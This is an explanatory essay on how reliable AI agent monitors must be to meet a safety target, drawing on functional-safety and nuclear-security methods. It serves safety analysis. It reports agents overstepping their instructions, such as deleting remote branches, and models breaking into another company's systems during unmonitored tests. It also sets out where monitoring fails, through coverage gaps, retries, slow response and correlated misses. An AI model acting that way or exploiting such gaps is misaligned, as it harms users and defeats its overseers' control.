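# How Reliable an AI Monitor Must Be: Deriving Requirements from a Safety Target

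## What AI monitors do and what it means to require reliability of them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, such as editing code, running commands or starting experiments. The companies that build the most capable models now run far more agents on their own research and engineering than their staff could follow. They therefore use monitors, which are models or programs that read an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and score how suspicious they are. If the score is high, a person reviews the case or the system stops the action.

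People read very few of the transcripts that monitors check, where a transcript is the record of one agent's session. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from the developer Anthropic's figures that agents on its most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 of them, and people read about 50.

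How reliable a monitor must be in such a setting depends on the safety target and the control protocol. The safety target is the largest probability or rate of serious harm that the developer allows for the whole system. The control protocol is the set of rules for what the monitor sees, what triggers a review or a block, and what happens next. It is hard to judge whether a monitor is accurate enough without knowing both.

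### One action, from command to response

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of development in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

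In a typical arrangement, that command first has to reach a monitor at all. If it does, the monitor reads it along with some context, such as the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and gives it a score. A threshold turns the score into a verdict, and a case above the threshold gets a flag. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful cases at the price of more false alarms. (A score need not be a probability. Where a monitor does report probabilities, their agreement with what actually happens is its calibration, a separate property from its error rates.)

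Flags then usually go through a filter, often a slower and more careful model, which discards those that look harmless on a second reading. A person audits the rest. If the person decides the behaviour is a real problem, someone still has to stop the agent, cut off its access or restore the branches.

The case can be lost at any of these points. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, focuses on the filters. Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that its staff construct to contain harmful actions. It reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) treat coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review as separate things for an outside assessor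 to check. The relevant measure for a safety target is the end-to-end detection probability, which is the chance that the system captures a harmful act, flags it and passes it on, and that someone recognises it in time to prevent the harm.

The "in time" condition is hard to meet. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three lags: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run until two and a half hours after that. Almost all of the exposure came from the last lag, which a better monitor would not have shortened.

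### Blocking and offline monitoring

A blocking monitor gives its verdict before the action runs. Some coding agents already work this way in production. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) notes that in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a separate model approves or stops actions in place of the human who would otherwise click "approve". An offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. In the case of the deleted branches, a blocking monitor can prevent the deletion, while an offline monitor can at best tell someone to restore the branches and to stop the agent from deleting branches again.

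A blocking monitor delays every action it reviews, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work, so developers have reason to keep it fast and to exempt whatever looks routine. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, allows file reads and edits inside the user's project without consulting the monitor. An offline monitor doesn't delay any actions, so it can take longer over each case and read a whole session at once.

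When a monitor blocks an action in auto mode, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, since most lead to only one retry. But Pistillo and colleagues observe that blocking monitors generally stop individual actions and leave the agent running, so the relevant miss rate covers a series of attempts and can be higher than the rate for a single attempt.

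### What "trusted" promises

Much research on monitoring assumes that the agent may be trying to cause harm. The monitor is usually an AI model too, so the same concern applies to it. Developers usually address this by using a trusted monitor, a model that they judge unlikely to hide misbehaviour on purpose and that is typically weaker than the agent.

Calling a monitor trusted is a judgement about its intent, not its competence. A trusted monitor can still misread a command, lack the context to understand it, or fail to follow work that is beyond its ability. The weakness that makes a model easier to trust also makes it more likely to misjudge a stronger agent's work. When Anthropic looked at the dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, it found that in most of them the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted, for example by taking a general request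 to tidy up as consent to a drastic and specific step. Trusting a monitor therefore rules out only deliberate misses, and the rate of other misses still has to be measured.

### Counting the outcomes

A monitor can flag a harmful action, miss a harmful action, flag a harmless one, or let a harmless one pass. Anthropic's article reports that auto mode's full two-stage check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The table applies those rates to an imaginary batch of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful.

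| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor doesn't flag, here 17 in 100. Recall is the share of harmful cases it does flag, 83%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 400 in 99,900, or about 0.4%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 0.1%.

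The base rate depends on the agents and their work, not on the monitor, but it affects how likely a flag is to point to real harm. In the table, about one flag in six does. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would give the auditors nearly as many flags to read, but only about one in fifty would point to real harm.

The same figures show what a filter does. Auto mode's first stage alone has a miss rate of 6.6% and a false alarm rate of 8.5%. On the imaginary batch, it would catch 93 of the harmful actions and raise about 8,500 false alarms. The second stage removes about 8,100 of those false alarms but also dismisses ten of the harmful actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many flags people can read and what the ten actions would have done.

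The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The true rate may well be higher. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the test set could not include actions that nobody noticed.

These rates describe only the activity that the monitor sees. Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches a monitor. Suppose the batch in the table was only 80% of the agents' work, and harmful actions were equally common in the rest. Another 25 harmful actions would then have gone unscored, and recall over all the agents' work would be 66% instead of 83%.

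Even that assumes harm is spread evenly, which it may not be. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic went unmonitored. But its monitors did not run on certain cybersecurity tests, and during those tests, in July 2026, its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A developer can therefore monitor nearly all of its traffic and still miss the most dangerous work. Developers are widening coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

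### Asking the question backward

Most evaluations measure how good a monitor is by running it on a set of cases and reporting a miss rate and a false alarm rate. Deriving a requirement means working backward from the harm the developer will tolerate to the highest acceptable miss rate, given the expected number of harmful attempts and what the protocol does with a flag.

Anthropic comes close to this when it writes that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the comparison. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had let the agent run with no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who had carefully approved every action, though such users may be rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later trial in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it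 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence for preferring the monitor to approving requests out of habit, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. It does not establish that an 11% miss rate is low enough for any particular use, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

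Safety engineers met the same problem in monitors for self-driving cars and drones. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car whose software detects pedestrians and brakes for them. They added a monitor that stopped the car whenever the camera image lost contrast or objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible, and ran 53 simulations with various image faults. Scored as a plain error detector, the monitor did well. By their figures, it caught about 76% of the pedestrian detector's errors, with a false alarm rate of about 9%.

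They then scored the whole system. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but cut the car's running time by 80%. The two scores differ because most detection errors would never have led to a collision, while a single false alarm in one frame stopped the car for the rest of the run. These are small simulations of a crude monitor, so the numbers do not apply to AI agents. But the two ways of scoring very likely differ for agents too, because an agent's actions also vary enormously in how much damage they can do, and a long task gives many chances for a false alarm.

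### Single acts and long plans

Whether a monitor is reliable enough can depend heavily on the protocol and the kind of harm. Suppose an agent is about to wipe a database that has no backup, and the monitor has a miss rate of 17%. If the monitor blocks the actions it flags, roughly one such attempt in six succeeds, which is far too many for most purposes. If it reviews actions offline, every attempt succeeds, even with a miss rate of 1%, because the deletion is over before anyone reads the flag.

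The same monitor looks much stronger if the harm needs a series of steps over several days, the monitor scores each step, and one confirmed flag is enough to end the plan. If its misses were independent, fewer than one plan in a thousand would get through even four steps unnoticed. But a monitor that misjudges the first step may misjudge the other three for the same reason, and if a plan runs entirely outside the monitor's coverage, none of its steps are scored.

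Developers' safety arguments follow this division. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) found that its evidence about Claude Opus 4 was strongly reassuring about harms that need long, reliable and undetected execution, but less so about harms from one-off actions. That evidence concerned the model's abilities as well as the monitoring, but the asymmetry is the same. The company's August 2026 report handles reversible and irreversible threats separately. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary of that report, the argument for reversible threats is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would be monitored, and the company would detect at least one and respond. The first step of this argument fails for an irreversible act, because the model may need to succeed only once.

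### What form a safety target can take

A target can be a probability per year, for example at most one chance in a thousand that the company's agents cause a serious harm in the next twelve months. This form is closest to what the public cares about because it covers all of the agents together. It also becomes stricter for each agent as use grows, because doubling the number of agents under the same yearly limit roughly halves the risk each may carry.

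A rate per task is easier to test against because monitors assess one case at a time, but it can make the total seem smaller than it is. If each of Anthropic's weekly transcripts counted as a task, a limit of one serious harm in ten million tasks would permit five serious harms a week, even at the lower estimate of 50 million transcripts. In either form, the target has to define serious harm. It also has to specify whether the limit applies to agents as they normally behave or to an agent that is already trying to do damage, because the second requires much more of the monitor.

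The third form is a verbal grade, which Anthropic's risk reports use. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and said it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. In August 2026 the company raised its grade for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

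Reporting a grade of this kind is arguably more honest than reporting an unsupported number, and outsiders can see from a change of grade whether the risk is rising or falling. But a permitted miss rate can't be derived from the grade until someone decides what probability "low" stands for. "Low" could mean one chance in a hundred a year or one in ten thousand, and, all else equal, the second allows a monitor only about a hundredth as many misses as the first.

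## Theory: from a tolerable risk to a permitted miss rate

Once a developer has quantified the risk it will tolerate, it can derive a permitted miss rate by comparing that risk with the harm its agents would do if unmonitored. Engineers in chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations have set requirements this way for decades. They call the field functional safety because it deals with the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when something goes wrong.

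### How functional safety sets a requirement

The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published between 1998 and 2000. It covers automatic protection systems, such as one that cuts off the feed to a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the protection, then decide how often they could tolerate it. They divide the first figure by the second to get the required risk reduction factor. One divided by that factor is the permitted probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does nothing when it should act.

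Suppose a reactor would burst once every ten years without a shutdown system, and its owner will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The system has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail in at most one emergency in 500, a probability of 0.002. The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and 0.002 falls in level 2. The last column of the table shows the share of harmful acts that a monitoring arrangement would have to catch in time at each level.

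| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Equivalent detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

If even a level 4 system would leave too much risk, the engineers have to add another kind of safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve.

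A "demand" is an occasion on which the system has to act. An airbag's electronics run whenever the car does, but they face a demand only in a crash. Similarly, a monitor may read millions of transcripts a week but faces a demand only when an agent attempts something harmful. The table applies to functions that face a demand no more than once a year. For functions that face more frequent demands, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour, largely because a broken device stays broken until someone repairs it. A monitor usually misses individual cases and keeps working, so the per-demand figure suits it better even when demands are more frequent.

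Engineers choose the level from the consequences of a failure, without looking inside the control system. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the same method therefore works when the control system is an AI. That seems right for setting a requirement, but showing that a monitor meets it is harder. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from long records of similar valves. A monitor's misses depend on what it reads, and it may miss harmful acts in one kind of transcript nearly every time and in another almost never. Its probability of failure therefore depends partly on which harmful acts the agents attempt. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in aircraft, trains and cars, where a machine-learning component's behavior is determined by data rather than by written instructions,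 as in ordinary software.

### The same derivation for a monitor

Let *a* be the number of harmful attempts that a developer's agents make in a year, *s* the chance that an attempt does serious harm if nobody stops it, and *D* the end-to-end detection probability. The expected number of serious harms in a year is the number of attempts, times the share that go undetected, times the chance that an undetected one does harm. The requirement is

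*a* × *s* × (1 − *D*) ≤ target.

Take a target of 0.001 serious harms a year, or one in a thousand years at the present scale of use. Suppose that the agents make two harmful attempts a year and that one in twenty would do serious harm if it went ahead. Without monitoring, the company should expect 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 serious harms a year, or one every ten years. Monitoring has to cut this by a factor of 100, so *D* must be at least 0.99, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. All three inputs are invented for the example.

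Specialists in physical security use nearly the same formula. The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, calculates the risk of sabotage as the frequency of attack, times the chance that the guards fail to stop it, times the consequence. It splits the guards' success into the probability that they reach the attacker in time and the probability that they then win the fight. For an AI agent, the second probability depends mostly on whether the person who sees the flag has the authority and the means to stop the agent and undo its work.

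The formula can also be expressed in terms that Guerin and colleagues proposed for machine-learning monitors alongside their driving simulations. Safety gain is the harm that a monitor removes, and residual hazard is the harm that remains. Together they equal the hazard of the unmonitored system. In the example, the unmonitored hazard is 0.1, the safety gain must be at least 0.099, and the residual hazard can be at most 0.001. Their third measure, availability cost, is the amount of useful work that the monitor prevents. The formula doesn't include this measure, so it can't be used to determine how many false alarms are acceptable.

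The factor *s* accounts for everything other than the monitor that can keep an attempt from causing serious harm. If the developer restricted its agents' access so that only one unstopped attempt in 200 did serious harm, a detection probability of 0.90 would be enough. Restricting access is the equivalent of fitting a relief valve, and it may well be cheaper than improving a good monitor tenfold. Anthropic's auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, could meet the target of 0.001 only if *a* × *s* were below about 0.006, which is less than one serious harm in 170 years without any monitor.

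Aviation has a much stricter target. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Over a year of continuous operation, that is about 0.000009 failures, roughly a hundredth of the target in the example. To meet it with the same two attempts a year, the monitoring could miss only about one attempt in 11,000. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure applies to each aircraft and the example covers all of a company's agents, but it shows roughly how modest 99% is by the standards of other industries.

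### Dividing the permitted misses among the stages

A detection probability of 0.99 is a requirement on the whole chain from the agent's action to the person who stops it. If the response is fast enough, a condition that comes up again below, the chain breaks down as

*D* = coverage × monitor recall × filter recall × reviewer recall.

No factor can exceed 1, so *D* can't be higher than the smallest factor. If monitoring covers 98% of harmful attempts, *D* is at most 0.98, below the required 0.99, even if the monitor, filter and reviewer are perfect. If coverage is 99.9%, and the filter and the reviewer each pass on 99.8% of the harmful cases they receive, the monitor needs a recall of 0.99 / (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.998), or about 0.995. It may therefore miss about 0.5% of the harmful attempts it checks.

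When the losses are this small, the total is close to their sum. Coverage accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the permitted 1%, the filter for 0.2 and the reviewer for 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for the monitor. A developer can therefore divide the 1% among the stages and allow more loss where improvement is hardest. But 99.8% is hard to reach for a tired reviewer with a queue of flags, or for a filter designed to discard most flags. On Anthropic's figures for auto mode, the second stage kept only about 89% of the harmful actions that the first had caught, a loss about eleven times the entire permitted 1%.

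In a layer of protection analysis, chemical engineers list the safeguards that would all have to fail before an accident and multiply their failure probabilities. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) does this for a plant run jointly by people and AI, with four layers: the basic control system, an alarm that an operator answers, an automatic shutdown system and a manual shutdown. If each layer failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. A monitoring pipeline, by contrast, catches a harmful act only if every stage works, so four stages that each work nine times in ten catch only 66% of harmful acts. Although an extra shutdown layer lowers the risk at the plant, adding a second filter to the pipeline raises the risk unless it frees the reviewers to do their job much better.

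The same paper cautions that human layers are not as separate from the machines as the multiplication implies, because an operator usually acts in response to an automatic system's failure. This also applies to a reviewer who sees only the cases, and perhaps only the summaries, that a model has chosen.

Security engineers have split detection into stages since the 1970s. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) described a method for calculating the probability of interrupting an attack from detection, assessment, communication, delay and response time. A more recent account from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, separates the probability that a sensor raises an alarm from the probability that a guard interprets it correctly. In the manual by Whitehead and colleagues, an alarm counts as a detection only after someone has assessed it. By that rule, a monitor's recall is only an upper limit on the share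 of attacks the developer detects.

The product of the recalls is exact only if each recall is measured on the harmful cases that reach that stage. Filter recall must be the share of correctly flagged cases that the filter passes on, and reviewer recall must be the share of those that the reviewer recognises. A developer that tests the three stages separately, on different collections of obvious attacks, can get a good recall for each and still calculate the wrong overall recall, because the filter may discard the cases that barely crossed the monitor's threshold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on certifying AI agents, says more generally that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine them.

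Coverage, likewise, has to mean the share of harmful attempts that monitors see, not the share of traffic. Suppose monitors cover 99.9% of traffic, but harmful attempts are ten times as common in the remaining 0.1%. About 1% of the attempts then go unseen, which uses up the entire permitted miss rate even if the monitors catch every attempt they see. OpenAI's unmonitored cybersecurity tests make such a concentration realistic.

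It also matters how severe the missed attempts are. Suppose that 1.8 of the two attempts a year are mild and rarely do serious harm (*s* = 0.02), while 0.2 are dangerous and often do (*s* = 0.32). Without monitoring, they would still cause 0.1 serious harms a year. A system that catches every mild attempt and misses a tenth of the dangerous ones has an overall *D* of 0.99, but it allows 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.0064 serious harms a year, more than six times the target.

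*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method it calls risk budgeting. Its example is a car's automatic emergency braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The method divides that limit among failure modes and weights each by how often the car meets the conditions for it, so the system can have a higher failure probability in rare conditions than in common ones. For AI agents, the weights would also have to reflect severity, since deleting a test file and deleting a customer database would otherwise each count as one "harmful action".

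Budgets of this kind need some slack. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continually estimating AI risk, divides a total risk budget among datasets, hardware and models. It notes that one component can exceed its share without breaking the total limit if another is below its own. It also requires the budget to cover any risk that the division into components misses. In a monitoring pipeline, if four stages use up exactly 1%, nothing is left for risk from interactions between them.

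### Harm that takes several acts

The calculation so far assumes that one undetected act is enough for serious harm. Suppose instead that the harm takes three acts, the system checks each of them, and catching any one in time ends the plan. If *a* now counts plans instead of single acts and the other numbers stay the same, at most 1% of plans may go wholly undetected. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three acts is the miss rate cubed, so a miss rate of about 21.5% per act is low enough. A *D* of about 0.785 for each act then meets the same target, compared with the 0.99 needed when one act was enough for harm.

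If misses are fully correlated, a system that misses the first act will also miss the other two. The chance of missing the whole plan then equals the chance of missing one act, so the two extra checks don't help and the requirement goes back to 0.99.

Real monitors presumably fall somewhere in between, and modelling their shared failures is a separate subject. But if more than 1% of plans are of a kind the monitor never recognises, perhaps because it lacks the expertise to follow the work, it can't meet the target even if it catches every other plan. A developer that wants credit for several chances at detection therefore has to show that such plans are rare, and a good average score on single acts doesn't show that.

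If the misses are independent, a long plan also helps the developer by making the requirement less sensitive to the guess about *a*. If there were ten times as many plans, only 0.1% could go undetected. The permitted miss rate would then fall from 1% to 0.1% for a one-act harm, but only from 21.5% to 10% for a three-act harm.

Retries, by contrast, make the requirement stricter. Under auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row, an agent could have three tries at a harmful act, and the monitor only has to miss one of them for the harm to occur. If the misses are independent, the miss rate for each try has to be below about 0.33% to keep the overall chance of harm under 1%. Correlation between misses loosens this limit. With full correlation, a monitor that catches the act once will catch it every time, so the permitted miss rate returns to 1%. If misses are correlated, then, assuming independence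 makes the requirement too loose when harm takes many acts and too strict when one act is enough.

### Time to detection as a separate requirement

Recall does not measure how quickly a monitor detects a problem. Functional safety engineers also specify how quickly a protection system must bring the plant to a safe state before an accident becomes unavoidable. For a single irreversible act, the available time is zero, so an offline monitor contributes nothing to *D*.

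For longer plans, Whitehead and colleagues use a measure they call timely detection. They work backward from the end of the attack to the critical detection point, the last point at which the attacker's remaining steps would still take longer than the guards need to respond. Detection counts toward the probability of interruption only if it happens before this point.

The effect can be large. Suppose a harmful plan takes four hours, with one visible act at the start of each hour and the damage at the end of the fourth. The monitoring catches each act with probability 0.7, and misses are independent. If the company needs 30 minutes from an act to a complete stop, all four acts leave enough time, and it stops 99.2% of such plans. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the stop came about two hours and 48 minutes after the action. At that speed, only the first two acts leave enough time,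 and the company stops 91% of the plans. With the same monitor, the slower response allows nine times the share of successful plans that the target permits.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, explicitly treat this as a hazard in which the agent works faster than the people and systems overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene. The one relevant public figure they have is OpenAI's reported review delay of about 30 minutes for its internal coding agents. In their model of a typical developer, the delay starts when the interaction ends, so an early act in a day-long session could wait many hours for review. The 30 minutes also exclude the time needed to fix the problem.

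A monitor's verdict can come too late to inform the decision it was meant for. For example, an agent writes code, a developer submits it, and reviewers approve it for the shared codebase. If the monitor reads the session only after it ends, the code may already be in use when the score arrives. In that case, the reviewers relied on the developer's endorsement and the agent's own explanation of its work.

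A developer can shorten its response time or lengthen the time that harm takes. Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the agent down or holding back its output whenever oversight falls behind. In physical security, locks and walls also delay intruders, but delay before detection is useless because nobody is responding yet. Likewise, holding an agent's code for a day helps only if the monitoring finishes within that day and someone acts on the result.

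### The objection that the numbers do not exist

The derivation needs values for *a* and *s*, but there is no track record from which to estimate either for an AI agent that deliberately works against its developer. Carlucci and colleagues reject this kind of calculation for what they call loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside a company in time to prevent serious harm.

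They accept that such modelling can work in other areas, such as AI-assisted cybercrime, where analysts have a standard catalogue of the steps in an attack and decades of intelligence about real attackers. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of models' tendency to misbehave are too immature to make up for the missing evidence.

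Better data would not fully answer them. They also set aside fault trees and several related techniques, because these trace an accident to the failure of particular parts. They argue that in a complicated organisation, a hazard can arise from the interaction of parts that are all working as designed. If so, multiplying the recalls of the four stages could give the wrong *D* even when each recall is correct.

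Instead they apply three methods of hazard analysis to a generic AI company, which they reconstruct from public documents. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst maps who can give which commands and what information comes back, then asks how each command could do harm by being absent, wrong, mistimed or cut short. One dangerous case is an order to shut down an agent that arrives after the damage. This can happen even if nobody misjudges anything, because the safety team may recognise the problem at once but wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. The analysis produced about 250 scenarios with the help of a language model. These were grouped into some thirty types, and in several of them the basic problem is delay.

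Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in the plan itself. Carlucci and colleagues find that companies describe their monitoring in some detail but often leave out who is responsible for acting on it. In the published material, they find a named role with the authority to expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but none with the authority to restrict it. They note that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. Still, the formula assumes that detection leads to a stop, and an outsider can't check that assumption.

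The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to examine how ordinary variation could combine to cause trouble without any single failure. It identifies a pattern called correlated control drift, in which staff grant exceptions to access rules, drop monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure and all reduce the margin of safety. In a second, more sudden pattern, the company upgrades its agent to a new model, and the agents' behaviour changes overnight while the monitor remains tuned to the old model.

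Either pattern would make the company in the worked example miss its target. If the monitor, the filter and the reviewer each lose half a percentage point of recall, the share of missed attempts rises from 1% to about 2.5%. If *D* is 0.995 for eleven months but falls to 0.90 for one month after a model upgrade, that month raises the average miss rate for the year from 0.5% to about 1.3%.

These findings are hypotheses about how monitoring might fail. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, although FRAM is meant for observing work as people actually do it. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to the safeguards. They refuse to rank the hazards or assign them probabilities because, they say, this would create "a false impression of quantitative grounding". That restraint is defensible, but a developer can't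 determine from a list of unranked hazards whether a miss rate of 5% is acceptable.

### Requirements that assume an attempt

Nuclear security analysts have long lacked a reliable attack rate, and they usually leave it out of their calculations. Whitehead and colleagues write that the frequency of attack is very difficult to determine, and that engineers designing a plant's defences typically assume an attack happens and calculate the conditional risk, which is the expected harm given an attack. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* similarly argues that analysts should measure what they can determine about the facility, since good data on threats is lacking or comes too late.

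For a monitor, the conditional requirement might be that if an agent attempts to destroy production data, the system stops it at least 99 times in 100. A developer can test this by staging attempts. The developer still has to choose the threshold and say whether it assumes a careless agent or one that intends harm, but it doesn't have to guess how often agents will try.

Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, gives several reasons besides the lack of data to distrust attack probabilities. He cites Norman Rasmussen, a founder of nuclear risk assessment, who argued in 1976 that security risks do not behave like random equipment failures. An attack depends on someone's motives, abilities and alternatives, all of which can change suddenly. It also depends on the defences, since a better-guarded site may deter an attacker or send them elsewhere. The terms in the formula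 are therefore not independent, because raising *D* can change *a*.

Something similar could hold for AI agents. If monitoring one kind of work more closely led to more attempts in another, a detection rate averaged over last year's attempts would overstate next year's rate. Physical security deals with this by judging a site by the route on which an intruder is least likely to be interrupted. For agents that might cause harm deliberately, the requirement would likewise apply to the least well monitored kind of work in which an agent could do serious harm, rather than to the average.

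Wyss also criticizes designing against one fixed, assumed attacker, so his criticism partly applies to the conditional approach too. He proposes ranking attack scenarios by how difficult they are and how much harm they would do, then dealing with the easy, harmful ones first. That would help a developer decide where to improve its monitoring, but not when the monitoring was good enough.

The developer can use the formula to help with that question by solving it for *a*. Suppose that tests show a *D* of 0.95 and that *s* is 0.05. The target of 0.001 is then met as long as the agents make no more than 0.4 harmful attempts a year, or one every two and a half years. The developer only has to judge whether the true rate could plausibly be higher than 0.4, not estimate the rate itself. People who disagree about the rate can also see what their disagreement implies for the target.

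For comparison, Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI reported roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations from its internal monitoring in five months. An escalation is not the same as an attempt at serious harm, but if even one in a thousand were such an attempt, there would be about 2.4 attempts a year, six times too many for that system.

The next table shows how the required detection probability for a one-act harm changes with the assumptions when the target is held at 0.001 a year.

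| Harmful attempts a year (*a*) | Chance that an unstopped attempt does serious harm (*s*) | Serious harms a year without monitoring | Required *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9999 |

Every tenfold error in *a* or *s* moves the requirement by one safety integrity level. For deliberate sabotage, informed estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100, so a single required value of *D* means little unless its assumptions are stated with it. Agents that accidentally overstep their instructions leave records, as the 52 real cases in Anthropic's test set show, so a developer with good logs could estimate *a* for accidents reasonably well. It therefore makes sense to set an ordinary yearly requirement for accidents and one that is conditional on stated assumptions for sabotage.

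The conditional approach does not address the point about interactions, because *D* depends on queues, procedures and the authority to act. A developer can address part of it by testing the whole chain at once, staging an attempt without warning the reviewers and timing how long it takes for someone to stop the agent. Nuclear plants hold comparable exercises with mock attackers. Whitehead and colleagues warn that these exercises are expensive, so plants usually run only a few and rarely get enough results to establish a probability with high confidence. Drills with software agents would be cheaper, but the reviewers' time would still limit their number, and the results may not hold after a model upgrade.

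The independence assumption deserves at least as much testing as the attempt rate, because getting it wrong for a three-act harm can change the permitted miss rate by a factor of more than twenty.

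## Theory: how much to audit and how many false alarms to allow

A monitor that flagged every action would have perfect recall, so it would satisfy any requirement that set only a detection probability. But it would be useless, because reviewers could read only a tiny share of its flags. A second requirement therefore has to limit false alarms, and a developer can derive that limit from the time its reviewers have.

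### From reviewers' time to a false alarm rate

Take a developer whose agents perform a million actions a week and whose staff can audit 50 cases a week, about as many as people read at Anthropic. If every flag goes straight to a person, the monitor can raise at most 50 flags per million actions, which is a false alarm rate of 0.005%. If a filter first discards 95% of the flags, the monitor can raise 1,000, and the limit relaxes to 0.1%. The general rule is

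false alarm rate ≤ audits available ÷ (harmless actions × share of flags that the filter passes on).

A stronger filter relaxes the limit further, but it also has to do much of the monitor's job. On the earlier estimates for Anthropic, roughly one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so the filter would have to discard about 99.95% of flags. In the earlier worked example, it could lose no more than 0.2% of the genuine cases. A filter that met both requirements would have to be an extremely accurate detector.

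Now suppose that one of the million actions is harmful and that the monitor catches such actions 90% of the time. Even if the filter never discards a genuine case, the reviewers can expect only 0.9 genuine cases among the 50 they read each week. Less than 2% of audited flags are therefore genuine, and the reviewers have to dismiss about 55 cases for every genuine one. An audited action is still about 18,000 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random.

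People may not take flags seriously even when they have time to review them. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for programs that watch computers for break-ins. Its example is a small site with one security officer, a million log records a day and two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day.

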